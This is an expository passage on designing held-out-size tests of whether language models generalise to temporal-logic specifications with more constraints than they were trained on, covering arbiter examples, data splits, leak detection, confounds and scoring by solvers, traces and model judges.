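# Testing whether language models generalise to specifications with more constraints than their training examples

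## What it means to generalise to more constraints

A formal specification states what a system or an output must satisfy, in a language with exact rules of meaning. Engineers write specifications for hardware circuits, communication protocols and controllers, and because the meaning is exact, a program can check a design against them. Most specifications are conjunctions, which are several requirements joined by "and". Each requirement is a constraint (papers also use "component", "guarantee", "conjunct" or "requirement"), and the number of constraints is the specification's size.

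Developers often train language models on specifications with only a few constraints. These models may not be able to handle specifications with more, and a held-out-size test is the direct way to find out. The tester fixes a training cap K, the largest size (number of constraints) among the training examples, and then tests the model only at a target size above K.

### From two clients to three

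A standard example in this field is the arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, among several clients. A client that wants the bus raises a request signal, and the arbiter answers with a grant signal. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, specify an arbiter for two clients with three constraints:

- □(r₁ → ◇g₁): after every request, client 1 eventually gets a grant.
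- □(r₂ → ◇g₂): the same for client 2.
- □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂): the two clients never hold a grant at the same time.

The notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds time to ordinary logic. Its formulas describe endless sequences of steps, and at each step every basic statement, or atom, is either true or false. The atoms here are r₁ ("client 1 is requesting"), g₁ ("client 1 has a grant") and their counterparts for client 2. The symbols ¬, ∨ and → mean "not", "or" and "if … then". □φ ("always φ") is true at a step if φ is true at that step and at every later one. ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true at a step if φ is true at that step or at some later one. So the first constraint requires a grant at the same step as the request or at some later step, even if that is a million steps later.

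English is less exact than the formula above. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) points out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step, or in some later step. The formula matches none of these readings, because it accepts a grant in the same step or any later one.

A third client adds three constraints. One is its own response constraint, □(r₃ → ◇g₃), and the other two forbid it from holding a grant at the same time as client 1 or client 2. The specification then has six constraints, made up of three responses and three pairwise exclusions. In general, n clients need n + n(n − 1)/2 constraints, so four clients need 10 and ten clients need 55. The n-client arbiter in *Safety Synthesis Sans Specification* (2020) uses the same kinds of constraint, with one exclusion for every pair, but its responses also have a deadline.

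A compact notation can hide this growth. *A High-Level LTL Synthesis Format* (2016) defines the Temporal Logic Synthesis Format, in which an engineer writes the arbiter once, with the number of clients as a parameter. Going from two clients to ten changes a single line. We therefore define a specification's size as the number of constraints after expansion.

Suppose that training stops at the two-client arbiter and specifications like it, so that K = 3, and that the test is the three-client arbiter, which has size 6. The training examples include both forms of constraint used in the test, but never so many at once. Unless the tester has taken care to include them, the atoms r₃ and g₃ will also be missing from the training examples.

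### Translating, judging and producing

How hard the step from three to six ought to be depends on what the model has to do with the specification.

In translation, the model receives requirements in English and can often write the LTL one constraint at a time. In LTLGuard, the model translates each requirement into its own formula or formulas, and a solver then checks the whole set for contradictions. The evaluation in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) separates the requirements further. Six models translated 15 requirements five times each, and each of the 450 resulting formulas counted separately. A model with this skill can treat the three-client arbiter as six small translations. As the specification grows, the added work is mostly leaving nothing out and keeping the names straight, although some phrases also become ambiguous, such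 as "the other client" when there are three clients instead of two.

In judging, the model receives a specification and a finished system and decides whether the system complies. Computer scientists call the exact, algorithmic version of this task model checking. Judging can also be split up in principle, because a system satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies every conjunct. The three-client case requires six verdicts, and a single "no" makes the overall verdict "no". In *Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking*, Krsmanovic, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) ran a held-out-size test on a similar task. They trained a model to match circuits with specifications that had one guarantee each, then tested it on specifications with several.

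Production differs because the model receives only the specification and must produce a system that satisfies it. This task is called reactive synthesis when the system is a circuit or controller that keeps responding to its surroundings. A circuit that never grants anything satisfies all the arbiter's exclusion constraints, and one that grants every client access at every step satisfies all its response constraints. Neither circuit helps in building an arbiter that satisfies both kinds of constraint, because the arbiter has to make the clients take turns.

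In *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns*, Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues (2021) trained a Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) to produce circuits from specifications. For the two-client arbiter, it generated a circuit that alternates between the two grants forever, regardless of the requests. This is the smallest correct solution. The same circuit satisfies five of the six constraints in the three-client specification, since clients 1 and 2 still get their turns and no two grants coincide, but it fails because client 3 never gets a grant. A designer can't fix this just by adding a separate part for client 3, because the old circuit already issues a grant at every step and would have to issue fewer. These constraints interact, in that meeting one limits how the design can meet the others.

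Not all constraints interact, so some specifications can be split into parts and solved separately. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing, 2021) presents an algorithm that does this, running a synthesis tool on each part. The split is safe if the parts share no output signals and together amount to exactly the original specification. Two unconnected two-client arbiters, each with its own bus, meet this condition. Together they have six constraints, as many as the three-client arbiter, but they can be solved as two separate problems of size 3. The three-client arbiter cannot be split because its exclusions tie every grant to every other. Two specifications of equal size can therefore require quite different things of a model that has to produce a system.

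In the worst case, checking a system is also easier than synthesising one. As Finkbeiner and Klein explain, checking a finished system against an LTL specification is in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows only polynomially. Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, and its running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential, because some short formulas have only enormous implementations.

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 specifications from the annual synthesis competition. GPT-5 solved 229, while ltlsynt, a conventional tool, produced 396 solutions. Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the competition's full set of 1,586 specifications, with up to two rounds of feedback from a model checker. GPT-5.5 solved 1,467, compared with 1,297 for ltlsynt, the winner of the 2025 competition. However,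 the competition's specifications are public and may be in the models' training data, so neither model's score is evidence of how it would perform on specification sizes absent from that data.

### Why training stops at small sizes

Only small specifications are practical to write and check. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that experts in industry still mostly translate requirements into LTL by hand, which is slow and prone to error. Ready-made data is also scarce. Krsmanovic and colleagues note that hardware firms keep their circuit designs confidential as intellectual property, so there is no large public collection of circuits paired with specifications.

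Researchers generate their own training specifications. Schmitt and colleagues assembled 200,000 by combining patterns from competition entries, and used a conventional synthesis tool to find the matching circuits. They stopped adding to a specification once it had ten guarantees or once the tool had run for 120 seconds. In a data set like this, the maximum number of constraints in a training example depends partly on how long the tool takes to find a circuit.

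The specifications that people want solved are often larger. One competition entry reproduced in *Natural Synthesis* describes a detector that must wait for signals from 27 clients. *Natural Synthesis* also took 57 families of specifications at the largest sizes in the competition, and the best conventional tools could solve 19 of them. Checking a model's LTL translations against the reference formulas was difficult too, and on average about 26 of the 57 comparisons reached the 30-minute time limit. Specifications with fewer components can also be hard to solve. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a buffer with only three receivers that two leading tools failed to solve as a whole within an hour.

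If what a model learns from specifications with 3 constraints carries over to those with 30, its developer can train it on small examples, which are easier to produce, and still use it on large specifications. Otherwise, the developer needs large training examples, which are harder to produce and which no existing tool can supply at some sizes.

### What counts as having seen a size

A model can encounter specifications of a given size in more than one way. One is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model that changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Formal Specifications from Natural Language*, Hahn, Tillman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter model to translate English into LTL. One of their data sets joined up to four standard patterns in each specification, on the grounds that real specifications are typically conjunctions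 of such patterns.

The alternative is in-context learning, which puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. LTLGuard, by Andresel and colleagues, searches a store of solved translations for those most similar to the new requirement and adds them to the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

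It is therefore incomplete to say that a model "has never seen size 6". Its fine-tuning data may stop at size 3 while the prompt contains a solved three-client arbiter. That would be a target-size example, meaning an in-context example as large as the specification under test, and it can change the result considerably. Pre-training, the original training on huge amounts of text, may also have included specifications of any size, and the tester seldom controls it.

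The same information can have different effects depending on whether a model is fine-tuned on it or given it in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name always before the description, and then asked for the name given the description. Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning but close to perfect when the whole data set was in the prompt. That experiment tested the reversal of facts rather than size. Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same examples from artificial grammars, which are nearer to formal specifications. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the training language, but the two methods did equally well on languages that differed from it. Neither result settles which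 method is better for larger specifications, but they show why a tester has to report what was in the training data and what was in the prompt.

### Productivity and systematicity

Testing models on examples larger than those they were trained on predates large language models. It comes from a debate about whether neural networks can handle language compositionally, building the meaning of a whole from its parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separates several abilities that the debate had treated as one. Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Productivity is the ability to handle larger structures than any seen before. The test for it is to train a model on shorter sequences and evaluate it on longer ones.

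Testing on held-out sizes measures productivity. To test systematicity, one could keep every specification at size 3 and hold out one pairing of constraints. In practice, productivity and systematicity are hard to test separately because a larger specification nearly always contains new combinations too. For example, the three-client arbiter has a constraint that includes both g₁ and g₃, which no two-client arbiter has.

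The best-known early experiment also mixed greater length with new combinations of phrases. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands such as "jump around left twice", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For the length split, the researchers trained recurrent networks, an older kind of neural network, on all the commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on the rest, which need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, compared with 99.8% on a random split of the same commands. But Lake and Baroni observe that some of the long commands also joined phrases that had never appeared together in training. Some of the errors also came from ending the output at the wrong point. When the researchers supplied the correct output length, the best network's score rose to 60.2%. These were small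 networks trained from scratch, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, classifies the length split as a test of productivity. The split does not carry over easily to specifications, because the number of actions is a poor measure of how many parts a command has. "Jump around left thrice" is four words long and takes 24 actions. In *Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis* (2022), Shi, Hong and colleagues extended SCAN so that a command could join any number of phrases with "and" or "after", and counted the phrases. They trained on commands with one to six phrases and tested on commands with seven to ten. The number of constraints in a specification is the same kind of measure.

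## Building the training and test sets

The training and test specifications in a held-out-size test should differ in their number of constraints and as little as possible in anything else. This is hard because adding constraints usually increases other things too, such as the specification's length.

### Choosing what to count

The counts that a tester might use move together in the arbiter, with one exception:

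| Measure | Two clients | Three clients | Four clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Different atoms | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Operators, including each "and" | 12 | 26 | 45 |
| Deepest nesting of □ and ◇ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding a third client to the two-client arbiter doubles the number of constraints, but it also raises the number of atoms from four to six and more than doubles the number of operators. If a model handles the two-client version and fails on the three-client one, any of these increases could be the reason. Nesting depth is the same in both specifications.

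Token count is a poor measure of how many constraints a specification has. Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads text, and two models can split the same formula differently. Renaming g₁ to "grant_to_client_1" also makes a specification longer without adding a constraint.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of English requirements and LTL formulas. They count the nodes in each formula's syntax tree, its nesting depth and the length of the English text. They also measure the formula's Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the endless sequences satisfying the formula. These measures suit their benchmark because they generate formulas at random, and a random formula need not be a conjunction. When testing the effect of the number of constraints, it makes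 sense to define size as that number and record the other measures for every specification, so that specifications with the same values on those measures can be compared.

The formula for a single constraint can also grow. *Lang2LTL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that translates English commands for a robot into LTL. In a demonstration, the system correctly translated "go to wooden bookshelf at least five times" but not "visit counter at least six times". Each command contains one constraint, but LTL has no counting operator, so each further visit adds another layer to the formula. Two commands are weak evidence, but a tester who wants to vary only the number of constraints should keep the number of repetitions within the range used in training.

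### Normalising the specifications

An engineer could write the whole two-client arbiter on one line:

□((r₁ → ◇g₁) ∧ (r₂ → ◇g₂) ∧ (¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂))

This formula is equivalent to the three separate constraints, so it should also count as size 3. A program can do most of the splitting with two rewriting rules, applied until nothing more splits. The first replaces □(φ ∧ ψ) with the equivalent □φ ∧ □ψ, and the second replaces φ → (ψ ∧ χ) with the equivalent (φ → ψ) ∧ (φ → χ). The first rule has no counterpart for ◇, because ◇(g₁ ∧ g₂) requires both grants at the same step, while ◇g₁ ∧ ◇g₂ allows them at different steps.

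The number of constraints in a specification is well defined only relative to a fixed list of templates, because a constraint can be split indefinitely. For any atom p, □φ is equivalent to □(φ ∨ p) ∧ □(φ ∨ ¬p), so one constraint can be rewritten as two, then four. The arbiter has two templates, the response □(r → ◇g) and the exclusion □(¬g ∨ ¬g′), and the size of a specification is the number of instances of these templates.

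Bayat and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their benchmark, where 578 of the 1,475 formulas are rewritings of others. When they plot accuracy against syntax tree size, they give each formula the size of the smallest equivalent formula in the benchmark.

Some constraints are redundant because the others already imply them. For example, adding □(r₁ → ◇(g₁ ∨ g₂)) to a specification whose only constraint is □(r₁ → ◇g₁) raises the count to 2 but rules out no further behaviour. To find redundant constraints, the tester replaces one constraint with its negation and uses a solver to check whether any sequence satisfies the resulting set. If none does, the original constraint is redundant, and the tester deletes it before checking the next.

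Comparing constraints in pairs can miss a constraint that is implied only by several others together. For example, if d₁ means that client 1 has finished, then □(r₁ → ◇g₁) and □(g₁ → ◇d₁) together imply □(r₁ → ◇d₁), but neither does alone. Deleting redundant constraints in a different order can also leave a different number of them, so the tester should set the order in advance.

After normalising, the tester should print training and test specifications in the same layout. Otherwise a model trained on specifications with one constraint per line might fail on a test specification because the layout is different.

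### Setting the cap and the target sizes

A tester who uses only one size above the training cap, K, can't distinguish a steady decline from a collapse just past the cap. It is better to test at K + 1, near 2K and further out. The test should also include new specifications no larger than K, because a model that fails on those has a problem other than size. The training set needs plenty of examples at the cap. If nine in ten training examples have a single constraint, a cap of 5 overstates how many constraints the model has been trained to handle.

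The cap also limits how many atoms can appear together in a training example. Each arbiter constraint contains two atoms, so a specification of size 3 has at most six, while the four-client arbiter has eight. With K = 3, a four-client test therefore exceeds the training examples in both constraints and atoms. With K = 5, a training example can contain response constraints for five different clients, which use ten atoms, so arbiters with up to five clients exceed the training examples only in the number of constraints.

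Holding out something other than size answers a different question, even when the held-out items are difficult. Liu and colleagues define three tests of this kind:

- The utterance holdout uses new English wordings of formulas that appear in training.
- The formula holdout uses new formulas built from templates that appear in training.
- The type holdout uses templates that don't appear in training at all.

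In an early version of the work, a fine-tuned GPT-3 correctly translated 93.86% of the commands in the utterance holdout. The full system, which must also identify the places a command mentions, reached 88.40%. Accuracy was lower on the formula holdout and, for every model, lowest on the type holdout.

None of the three holdouts is by itself a size holdout. An utterance holdout uses the same formulas in training and testing. The team's 15 templates produce 47 formula skeletons, which are formulas with placeholders for atoms, and several templates accept a list of places. "Visit" becomes ◇p₁ ∧ ◇p₂ for two places and gains a constraint with each further place. A formula holdout could withhold the three-place version but leave the two-place and five-place versions in training, so the model would only have to interpolate between sizes it has seen. A type holdout could withhold every instance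 of "patrolling", which requires the robot to keep returning to each place forever, but a two-place patrol is no larger than formulas the model has seen.

Any of these splits would become a size holdout if every withheld skeleton had more constraints than every skeleton in training. Liu and colleagues report accuracy by the number of propositions (their word for atoms), but this can differ from the number of constraints. For example, their "sequence visit" template for three places, ◇(p₁ ∧ ◇(p₂ ∧ ◇p₃)), is one constraint with three atoms.

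### Making the parts familiar

So that r₃ and g₃ appear in training, the tester can draw the two clients in each training arbiter from a pool of five. Training then includes arbiters for clients 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, which together contain all six constraints of the arbiter for clients 1, 2 and 3, word for word. The model still has to combine these constraints in the test.

The arbiter for clients 1, 2 and 3 still has six atoms, while each training arbiter has four. Two additional specifications separate the effect of more atoms from the effect of more constraints. The first consists of three response constraints for three clients, so it has three constraints and six atoms and can go into the training set. The second extends the two-client arbiter with ¬g₁ and ¬g₂, which forbid a grant at the first step, and □◇¬g₁, which prevents client 1 from holding the bus forever. It has six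 constraints but still only four atoms. If a model fails on it as often as on the three-client arbiter, the extra atoms probably did not cause the failures on the three-client arbiter. The added constraint types must also appear in small training specifications, because the type holdout in Lang2LTL shows how much an unfamiliar type can hurt performance.

The mix of constraint types can also change with the size of the specification. In the arbiter, exclusions are one of the three constraints for two clients, three of the six for three clients, and 45 of the 55 for ten. If a model is less accurate on exclusions than on responses, its accuracy per constraint will fall as clients are added, even if size itself has no effect. The tester can keep the proportions equal across sizes or include small specifications with the same proportions as the large ones.

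### Searching for leaks

A leak is any way that a test specification, or another specification of the same size, reaches the model before the test. The simplest leak is a copy with renamed atoms. Bayat and colleagues rename the atoms in each formula by order of first appearance, then discard any formula equivalent to one they already have. This removes most copies, but it can miss those that list the constraints in a different order. For example, □(r₁ → ◇g₁) ∧ □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) becomes □(a → ◇b) ∧ □(¬b ∨ ¬c). With its two constraints swapped, the same specification becomes □(¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ □(c → ◇a). The two renamed formulas are not equivalent, so both would stay in the data.

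Sorting constraints by type before renaming would catch this case, and trying every renaming would catch all such cases. The three-client arbiter has only 36 renamings that keep requests as requests and grants as grants. Ten atoms without such roles have more than 3.6 million renamings, so it helps to compare simple features first, such as the number of constraints of each type. Equivalence checks can also time out on large formulas, as many did in *Natural Synthesis*, so the tester should report how many pairs remain unchecked.

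For production tasks, the answers can leak even if the specifications do not. A circuit that rotates the grant among five clients also satisfies the arbiter specification for any two, three or four of them. A model that learned to output this circuit in training could pass every arbiter test with up to five clients without using the specification. The tester can detect this by model-checking each training answer against each test specification. If a training answer satisfies a test specification, a model's success on that specification is weak evidence of generalisation.

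Large specifications can also reach a model through its prompt or through data added late in a project. When Liu and colleagues compared their system with GPT-4, they put at least one example of every formula skeleton in the data set into GPT-4's prompt. This favoured GPT-4, but it meant that no skeleton was new to it. For the robot demonstration, they fine-tuned their own translator on another 120,000 examples, made by joining pairs of existing formulas with "and" or "or". This is a sensible way to improve a robot, but it can turn two formulas of size 3 into one of size 6, so a size cap set on the original data would no longer hold.

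The tester should count constraints in everything the model receives, including system prompts and documentation. Synthetic data needs the same check, done by a parser, because a language model asked to write specifications with at most three constraints will sometimes write four.

Testers can rarely search a model's pre-training data. Invented signal names and unusual combinations of constraints make it less likely that the model can recall an answer from that data, but the data may still include specifications with as many constraints as the test examples. A result from a pre-trained model therefore only supports a claim about generalising beyond the numbers of constraints in its fine-tuning data.

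### Controlling for what grows with size

Text length is the most obvious property that increases with the number of constraints. A model may fail on a large specification because the input is longer than those it was trained on, or because it stops writing too early. The tester can give some small training specifications long signal names and wordy English, so that the longest training inputs and outputs are at least as long as those in the test set. The tester can then compare a specification that has three constraints and long names with one of equal length that has six constraints and short names.

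The English text may also be wrong. Bayat and colleagues had three language models paraphrase the English version of each formula, then reviewed by hand the paraphrases that no tested model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised average success by about 9 to 11 percentage points. If paraphrasing errors are more common in long texts, scores on uncorrected data will fall with formula size for reasons unrelated to the model being tested. Reviewing only the failures also biases the results, because it can raise scores but hardly lower them. Reviewing a random sample at each size would be fairer.

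*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) shows how to vary the number of constraints while keeping the same distribution of sequence lengths. It uses image classifiers rather than language models. A network saw sequences of images, was told only whether each sequence satisfied a given formula, and had to work out each image's class from that. The formulas joined one to four constraints with "and" and were written in LTLf, a version of LTL for sequences that end. For every number of constraints, the researchers drew sequence lengths uniformly from 2 to 10, so longer sequences could not explain a drop in accuracy as constraints were added.

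Each constraint added two new classes, so the number of classes rose from two with one constraint to eight with four. With the best version of the method, image recognition accuracy fell from 99.9% to 89.2% over the same range, while the accuracy of random guessing fell from one in two to one in eight. The drop therefore reflects both more constraints and a harder recognition problem. These results also don't show whether a network can handle more constraints than it was trained on, since each network was trained and tested on the same formula.

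Andreoni and colleagues also point to a problem for judging tasks. The share of random sequences that satisfy a formula depends on their length, and for most of their templates it approaches 0 or 1 as sequences grow. For their experiment on length, they chose templates without this drift and combined them to keep the two answers as balanced as possible. Adding constraints causes a similar imbalance. If a random system has an independent 50% chance of satisfying each of six constraints, it satisfies all six only one time in 64, and a model that always answers "no" is right about 98% of the time. The tester should include equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant systems at each number of constraints. Each non-compliant system should violate exactly one constraint, because a system that violates several is easier to detect.

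#### Selection by satisfiability

Large random sets of constraints often contain contradictions, and testers usually discard those sets. Suppose any two constraints conflict with probability 5%, independently of other pairs. A set of n constraints contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that it has no conflicts is 0.95^(n(n − 1)/2). This is 86% for three constraints, 46% for six and 10% for ten.

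Discarding contradictory sets removes □ constraints more often than ◇ constraints because, on a single atom, □p conflicts with both □¬p and ◇¬p, whereas ◇p conflicts only with □¬p. This effect grows with the size of the set. The large specifications that remain therefore contain an unusually high share of undemanding constraints, or of constraints on separate atoms, and may be easier for a model than their size suggests.

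A satisfiable specification may still be impossible to implement as a circuit. Suppose we add □(g₁ → r₁) and □(g₂ → r₂) to the two-client arbiter, so that a client can hold a grant only while it is requesting one. Some sequences satisfy all five constraints, such as one in which nobody ever makes a request, but no circuit can guarantee them for every sequence of requests. If both clients request the bus at one step and never again, both need a grant at that step, which the exclusion constraint forbids. Time limits also affect which specifications enter a data set, and the 120-second limit in the one by Schmitt and colleagues favours large specifications that are easy to solve.

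Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, avoid discarding whole sets by adding constraints one at a time. Their benchmark asks language models for plans, such as a route through rooms with locked doors. The generator begins with a problem that has no constraints and finds a shortest plan for it. It then proposes a constraint such as "the green door is always locked" and keeps it only if it passes three checks:

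- It must rule out the original shortest plan, so that it has some effect.
- It must be consistent with the constraints already chosen.
- No earlier constraint may imply it, and it may not imply an earlier one.

After the last constraint is added, a conventional planner solves the whole problem, which confirms that a solution exists and gives the length of the shortest plan.

These checks are a good model for building specifications, but they have gaps. In the procedure printed for "always" constraints, the program compares each new constraint with the earlier ones one at a time, so it can miss a new constraint that two earlier ones together imply. It also compares the new constraint with the shortest plan for the unconstrained problem. A tenth constraint could rule out that plan but still permit the best plan for the first nine, and so make the problem no harder.

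Mantenoglou and colleagues tested models on problems with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 constraints. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76%, 30%, 26%, 10% and 0% of the problems. Each percentage comes from 30 problems, so the drop from 30% to 26% is a difference of one problem. The overall decline is far too large to be chance, but the number of constraints may not be its only cause, because constraints can also make the shortest plan longer. In an example from another environment in the benchmark, three constraints lengthen it from 4 actions to 14. The paper reports the average length of the shortest plan for each number of constraints. A tester could better separate the two effects by comparing problems whose shortest plans are equally long but which have different numbers of constraints. The training data of o3 is not public, so the test measures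 how well it handles many constraints, but not whether it can handle more than it saw in training.

One easy control deals with selection, unfamiliar atoms and hard constraint types together. The tester draws a few constraints at random from each large test specification and tests the model on them as a small specification. The small specification contains no conflicts if the large one had none. If the model fails on the small specifications as well, the constraints themselves are the problem. If it fails only on the large ones, the cause must be size, text length or the way the constraints interact.

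#### A ceiling from training on the target size

A model might fail on specifications with 10 constraints even if it had trained on specifications of that size. To find out, the tester trains a second copy of the model on a set that includes the target sizes, with the same number of examples and training steps. The second copy's accuracy on the test is the ceiling. If the model trained only on smaller specifications scores 40%, a ceiling of 45% means that the lack of large training examples explains little of the failure, while a ceiling of 95% means that it explains most of it.

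The ceiling requires correct answers at the target sizes, but for production there may be no tool that can supply them. Specification families with a known solution avoid this problem. For example, an arbiter can serve any number of clients by granting access to each in turn.

### A split for the arbiter family

The 15 constraints on the arbiter for five clients consist of five responses and ten exclusions. No constraint follows from the other 14, so no selection contains a redundant one. The rotating circuit satisfies all 15, so no selection contains a conflict that would force the tester to discard it. Random selections of any size contain, on average, twice as many exclusions as responses.

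There are 4,943 ways to choose one to five of these constraints. Because the clients are interchangeable, selections that differ only in the clients' numbers can be treated as the same specification, which leaves 101. A random split of the 4,943 would put renumbered copies of many test specifications into the training set. The split below therefore keeps all copies of a specification in the same set, and the counts below treat them as one. In the data, each specification appears with several choices of client numbers and in several English wordings.

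The task is to translate English to LTL rather than to produce a circuit, because the rotating circuit would be a correct answer to every specification in the table. Size 15 is missing because it has only one specification, which could not be used for both the test and the ceiling model. Size 12 has 13 specifications, which is a small number for a firm conclusion. A larger pool of clients would provide more specifications, but the cap would also have to rise so that the training set covered as many atoms as the test set.

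| Set | Size | Distinct specifications | Atoms in each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–5 | 81 | 2–10 | Fine-tunes the capped model (K = 5) |
| Same-size test | 3–5 | 20 | 3–9 | Measures accuracy on new combinations at trained sizes |
| Target test, just past the cap | 6 | 38, including the three-client arbiter | 4–10 | Shows whether accuracy collapses at K + 1 |
| Target test, twice the cap | 10 | 26, including the four-client arbiter | 5–10 | Measures the decline further out |
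| Target test, largest | 12 | 7 | 7–10 | Measures the decline at the far end |
| Ceiling training | 1–5, 6, 10 and 12 | 151: the 81 above and 70 larger ones outside the tests | 2–10 | Fine-tunes the ceiling model on the same number of examples |

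## Scoring answers and setting the expected decline

Marking must be as accurate for specifications with 12 constraints as for those with 3. A marking method that rejects more correct answers as specifications grow will make a model that generalises well seem to fail, while one that accepts more wrong answers can hide a real failure.

### Marking an answer

The simplest method compares the model's formula with a reference formula, character by character. This rejects every correct answer that differs in form from the reference, and the number of such answers grows quickly with the size of the specification. Reordering the constraints and swapping the two halves of each exclusion gives 12 ways to write the two-client arbiter and 5,760 ways to write the three-client arbiter. A model that follows the order of the English text will match the reference more often than one that groups the exclusions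 together, even if both are correct.

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) measured this error on a similar task. A language model translated requirements for robots into queries for a verification tool, and only 25 of the 72 queries (34.7%) matched the reference exactly. A language model acting as judge accepted another 31, which raised the accuracy to 77.8%. Some differences were as small as writing "B and A" for "A and B".

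A solver handles such differences reliably. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent when no sequence satisfies one but not the other, so the solver checks that φ ∧ ¬ψ and ψ ∧ ¬φ are both unsatisfiable. Andresel and colleagues accept any equivalent formula when they score LTLGuard. Their results show that checking syntax alone is not enough. On 70 requirements, the full system with the small model Mistral-7B produced syntactically valid LTL 92.8% of the time but a correct formula only 38.5% of the time.

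Equivalence checks still reject reasonable answers when the English is ambiguous. On 36 difficult requirements, one version of LTLGuard scored 50.0% against the reference formulas and 63.9% when other plausible readings also counted. These rejections become more common as constraints are added. If the reference excludes a legitimate reading of one constraint in 20, and the model uses that reading each time, the solver will reject 26% of its reasonable answers for specifications with 6 constraints and 46% for those with 12. The tester can avoid this by writing unambiguous English or by listing every acceptable formula in advance.

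A solver can also accept a wrong answer if the reference contradicts itself. Andresel and colleagues gave LTLGuard three conflicting requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model translated the second as □¬request, which means that requests never happen, when it should have said that grants never happen. Its combined formula and the correct one were both contradictory. All contradictory formulas are equivalent, so an equivalence check would have missed the mistake. Every reference in the test should therefore be satisfiable.

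Equivalence checks on large formulas can also time out, and the tester should not count a timeout as a wrong answer. Comparing one constraint at a time avoids most timeouts. If each constraint in the answer can be paired with an equivalent constraint in the reference, with none left over, the two conjunctions are equivalent.

Another way to score an answer is to run it on examples. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides two traces (sequences of steps) for each requirement, one that satisfies it and one that violates it. On the paper's search-and-rescue data, formulas from an existing translation system gave the right verdict on 75.0% of the satisfying traces and 79.4% of the violating ones, but they were right on both traces only 54.4% of the time. Direct comparison with the reference formulas also gave 54.4%, so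 checking both traces worked well as a scoring method on this data.

Two traces would not be enough for a large conjunction. Suppose clients 1 and 2 hold a grant at the same time in the violating trace for the three-client arbiter. A translation that contains only the exclusion for those two clients gives the right verdict on both traces, even though it omits five of the six constraints. The tester needs a violating trace for each constraint, and each trace should break only that constraint.

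For circuits, a model checker covers every possible sequence of inputs and can determine whether each constraint is met, though it may run out of time. Simpler checking programs can fail when constraints occur together. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, audited the checkers for an early version of a benchmark with 30 types of constraint on written text. The audit found discrepancies in 10.2% of the 55,962 reported failures. Some arose only when constraints were combined, so testing each checker on one constraint at a time would miss them. For example, when a response had to contain both a code block and a fixed number of sentences, one checker counted the full stops inside the code and found eight sentences instead of five.

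Using a language model as the judge is riskier still. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scored the same responses with fixed rules and with GPT-4o. With five instructions, 57.4% of responses passed under the rules and 81.5% under GPT-4o. With ten, 21.3% passed under the rules and 65.7% under GPT-4o. The measured decline was therefore about 36 percentage points with the rules but only about 16 with GPT-4o.

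This also casts some doubt on the 77.8% reported by Tagliaferro and colleagues. They ran all their experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the judge was apparently the same model that wrote the queries. In one scenario it accepted all 25 queries that differed from the reference, compared with 6 of 19 in the other two. Exact matching clearly underestimated the model, but by how much is uncertain. For LTL, a tester can check nearly every answer with a solver and ask a person to settle the rest.

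### Per-constraint and joint accuracy

Suppose that the test contains m specifications of size k (the lower-case k is the size under test, while K remains the training cap). Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the model handled constraint j of specification i correctly and 0 if it did not. Then:

- Per-constraint accuracy = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ
- Joint accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢₖ)

The product in the second formula is 1 only when the model gets every constraint in that specification right. Per-constraint accuracy and joint accuracy can therefore differ widely. Suppose a model makes four mistakes on four specifications of size 3, so its per-constraint accuracy is 8/12, or 67%. Joint accuracy is 0% if each specification contains one mistake, but 50% if one specification contains three mistakes and another contains the fourth.

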